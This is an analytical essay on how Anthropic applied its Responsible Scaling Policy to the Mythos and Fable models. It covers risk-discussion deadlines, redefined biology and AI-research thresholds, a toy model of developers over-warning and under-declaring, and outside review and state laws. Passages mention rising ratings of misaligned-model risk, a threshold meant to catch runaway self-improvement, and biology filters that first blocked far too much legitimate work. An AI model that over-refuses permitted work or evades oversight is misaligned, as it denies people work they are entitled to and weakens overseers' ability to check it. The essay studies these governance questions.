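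The RSP concentrates on the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems, and Anthropic says it is not meant to be comprehensive. This is why the company could write that catastrophic risks "remain low" in the same document that announced it was withholding Mythos. For legal purposes, Anthropic uses a separate framework with a much lower threshold, which includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, as a serious cyberattack could. OpenAI, by contrast, rates hacking and biological risks on the same scale.

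Adding a cyber threshold might not have kept Mythos off the market. Version 3 separates Anthropic's plans for itself, which apply regardless of what competitors do, from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. Anthropic promises to delay a model only in limited circumstances, such as when the model can dramatically accelerate AI research and the company has a clear lead. It argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

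On 2 April, five days before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic amended its Responsible Scaling Policy to make clear that it could pause a model even when the policy did not require it. Anthropic (2026) described this as a clarification, since version 3.0 had not forbidden such pauses.

According to the footnote, no rule required the restriction, so it is somewhat better evidence that Anthropic was willing to give up sales. But there was also no rule about when the restriction should end or what evidence would justify a wider release. Anthropic set those conditions itself and decided in June that it had met them.

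### Was the risk discussion published on time?

Version 3.0 does require Anthropic to publish a discussion when a new model changes the analysis in its latest Risk Report, a document it issues every three to six months. The discussion is due when Anthropic "publicly deploys" a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic published its discussion of Mythos Preview on 7 April, the day it announced the model.

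The essay *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos when required* argues that Anthropic probably published the discussion too late, because many launch partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic's policy does not define public deployment. The essay argues that if giving access to 40 more organisations in April counted as public deployment, so did giving it earlier to companies whose products run much of the internet. Anthropic might answer that neither counted. A footnote in the system card describes the model as not released, in which case the requirement never applied. But in the card's section on the release decision, Anthropic cites the requirement and satisfies it, which suggests that the company thought it did apply.

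According to the essay, it is harder to judge whether Anthropic met the 30-day deadline. Its staff began using Mythos on 24 February, 42 days before the discussion appeared. However, the 30 days start only when the company determines that the model poses the relevant risks, and the policy sets no date by which it must decide. Anthropic met the deadline if it made that determination on or after 8 March, or never made it. The company rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as "very low, but higher than for previous models", without saying whether the increase was significant.

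Version 3.4 rewords both requirements without closing these gaps. A few weeks' delay probably did little harm in this case, but the gaps matter because they let a developer choose when its obligations begin by choosing when to decide whether a system has crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 took effect on the same day that Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos, though neither document shows that one date influenced the other.

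### Restricting without declaring

A simple model shows how incentives could distort these decisions. Let *p* be the developer's estimate of the probability that a system is dangerous, *L* the loss it expects if it releases a dangerous system, *R* the revenue it would forgo by restricting the system, and *B* its gain from restriction, such as publicity. Releasing the system is worth *R* − *pL* and restricting it is worth *B*, so the developer restricts when

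$$p > \frac{R-B}{L}$$

Suppose *L* is 500 and *R* is 100. If restriction brings no gain, the developer restricts when *p* exceeds 100/500, or 0.20. If it brings a gain of 60, the cutoff falls to 40/500, or 0.08. A developer that estimates a 12% chance of danger would release the system in the first case and restrict it in the second, on the same evidence.

The developer must also decide whether to declare formally that the system has crossed a threshold. Suppose that a declaration costs *K* = 80, because it brings new obligations or alarms regulators, and that wrongly denying the danger costs *F* = 400 in penalties and lost trust. The expected cost of a denial is *pF*, so the developer declares when

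$$p > \frac{K}{F} = \frac{80}{400} = 0.20$$

With the gain of 60, its behaviour depends on *p* as follows:

| Estimated probability of danger | Restricts the system? | Declares a threshold crossed? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.08 | No | No |
| 0.08 to 0.20 | Yes | No |
| Above 0.20 | Yes | Yes |

Without the gain, both cutoffs would be 0.20 and the developer would declare every system that it restricted.

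A developer can over-warn and under-declare about the same system. Suppose that *L*, *R* and *F* are the same for the public as for the developer, but that *B* benefits only the developer. The public would then be better off with general release whenever *p* is below 0.20, so a developer that restricts access at 0.12 is over-warning. Suppose also that only 20 of the burden of a declaration falls on the public, and that the other 60 is inconvenience to the developer. The public would then want a declaration whenever *p* exceeds 20/400, or 0.05, so a developer that makes no declaration at 0.12 is under-declaring.

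This can happen without anyone lying, because tests rarely give a precise value of *p*. If staff could honestly defend any figure from 0.06 to 0.22, the figure they choose determines whether the company restricts the system and whether it makes a declaration. They also know which figure would suit their employer.

A developer has less reason to avoid declaring a system dangerous if it can keep selling the system afterward. If *K* were 20, it would declare the system dangerous above 0.05 but restrict access only above 0.08, so at 0.06 it would declare the danger and still sell the system. Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent look something like this, because safeguards let their developers treat them as dangerous without losing most of the sales.

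Mythos Preview looks more like a system between 0.08 and 0.20, which its maker restricts without a declaration. Anthropic treated biology in Fable 5 similarly. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that the company added protections against novel weapons while concluding that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold. The essay proposes keeping both thresholds and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model removes the bottlenecks in making a weapon.

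An unbiased developer could also restrict a system without formally finding that it had crossed a threshold. Restrictions are easy to reverse, so a developer may reasonably impose them on weaker evidence than a formal finding would need. For Mythos Preview, there was no cyber threshold to declare crossed. The model of developer incentives shows that incentives could lead developers to warn too readily and declare thresholds crossed too rarely, but its numbers are invented and it does not show that either happened.

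### Looking for bias in the actual calls

A company that changes a definition just before one of its models meets it may be showing bias. Anthropic has made several changes at awkward times. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get access through a jailbreak than through theft.

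A more important example is the CB-2 threshold, which version 3.0 applied to models able to "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing. In April 2026 Anthropic conceded that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this description because they made such people more productive. It said this was not the danger it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording.

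Anthropic revised the threshold on 26 May, two weeks before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To cross it, a model must now be able to substitute for one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the wording of the previous threshold.

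In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz thinks Mythos 5 probably crossed the line the policy was meant to draw, regardless of the technical definition. In one exercise, six teams used the model, and two of the three teams of general biologists outperformed all three teams of specialists. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

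There are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic changed the threshold to avoid crossing it. The company announced the planned change before Mythos 5 came out, and a threshold that many existing models meet is little use as a warning. The new definition is also stricter in one respect, since it covers weapons with consequences comparable to those of COVID-19, whereas the old one required far greater damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discloses the change. Crossing CB-2 would also have placed fairly light demands on the company, which would have had to extend its existing protections to more uses, study the most worrying routes to a weapon and share its recommendations with policymakers.

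The threshold for automated AI research has greater consequences, because crossing it can oblige Anthropic to delay a model or submit to outside review. The company changed the threshold's definition in April and again in July. It concerns a doubling of the rate of progress. If a normal year multiplied the effective resources behind AI ninefold, a year at double speed would multiply them 81-fold.

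The July version also makes clear that the threshold is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if it would be dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement and has found this hard to define. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and perhaps up to 3 times. Mowshowitz cites this estimate in rejecting the company's finding that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The estimate does not prove that the model had crossed it, since a company could get research done twice as fast without doubling the overall rate of progress. Even so, a threshold is a poor safeguard against wishful thinking if the developer redefines it while models are approaching it.

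The biology results are also hard to interpret, because Anthropic did not publish a score that would have meant CB-2 was crossed. Mowshowitz agrees with the November decision on Mythos 5.2 but asks what higher number would have changed it. Results from different exercises are not directly comparable. Graders put the work done with Mythos 5 at 72.5 days and the work done with the newer Mythos 5.2 at 15, presumably because the tasks differed. Anthropic acknowledged in April that its models were reaching the limits of its objectively scored tests and that its decisions increasingly relied on subjective judgement.

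Anthropic has sometimes revised its judgements to be less favourable to itself. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that the August Risk Report downgraded the company's February verdict. The filters had been off for 11 months of exchanges with contractors. Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" in June to "low" by November. These revisions are evidence against a simple policy of playing down danger, though the February verdict had evidently been too favourable.

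Signs of over-warning are fewer. The claims about Mythos Preview's ability to find software flaws went further than the evidence, and Fable 5's biology filters at first blocked far too much. Anthropic loosened those filters in August, though *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology. A developer that wanted above all to make its system look dangerous would have had little reason to loosen the filters.

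The record therefore gives more reason to suspect that developers are reluctant to declare a threshold crossed than that they are eager to warn, but it does not establish either. It also comes mostly from Anthropic's own disclosures. A developer that published less might look less biased because critics would have fewer awkward dates to compare.

### Who can check the call?

Independent evaluators can test a model and publish results that its developer would not have published. METR's tests of Mythos 5 supported Anthropic's view that the model could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR later estimated a 1.9-fold acceleration, which critics could cite against the company's judgement. But evaluators usually depend on developers for access, and Anthropic still makes the final decision.

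People without access to a system can examine only what its developer publishes. *Review of the CB risk determination* assessed Anthropic's CB-2 decision on Mythos 5.1, a September model. Anthropic held the rating "with some uncertainty". The reviewers urged the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with human participants and commission independent risk assessments.

Under the RSP, Anthropic must commission a full outside review if it has significantly redacted the Risk Report and concludes that a model has crossed the AI research threshold. If it wrongly concludes that the model has not crossed the threshold, it also avoids the review most likely to expose the mistake. Since April, the trust that chooses most of Anthropic's directors has been able to request a review in other cases, and it must approve the reviewers, who cannot have a financial interest in the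 company. A separate yearly review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the Risk Reports as a gain in transparency but notes that they "still largely rely on self-reporting". Employees provide another check, because they can report suspected breaches anonymously and Anthropic promises to protect them from retaliation. The July revision narrowed the group that must receive the fully unredacted report from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

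State laws are beginning to impose obligations that companies cannot rewrite. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and bars materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban could in principle apply to exaggerated warnings as well as false reassurance, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and this exemption would cover most disputed decisions about thresholds. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

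In the model, such laws work by raising *F*, the cost of wrongly denying a danger. If *F* doubled to 800, the developer would declare above 0.10 instead of 0.20, and would restrict without declaring only between 0.08 and 0.10. But New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, and Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Damage to a company's reputation would matter more, but only if someone discovered the false denial.

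Illinois may make discovery more likely. It is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). But if auditors check only whether a developer followed its own framework, they could approve a framework with gaps. The RSP in April 2026, for example, had no threshold for the danger that led the company to withhold its model.
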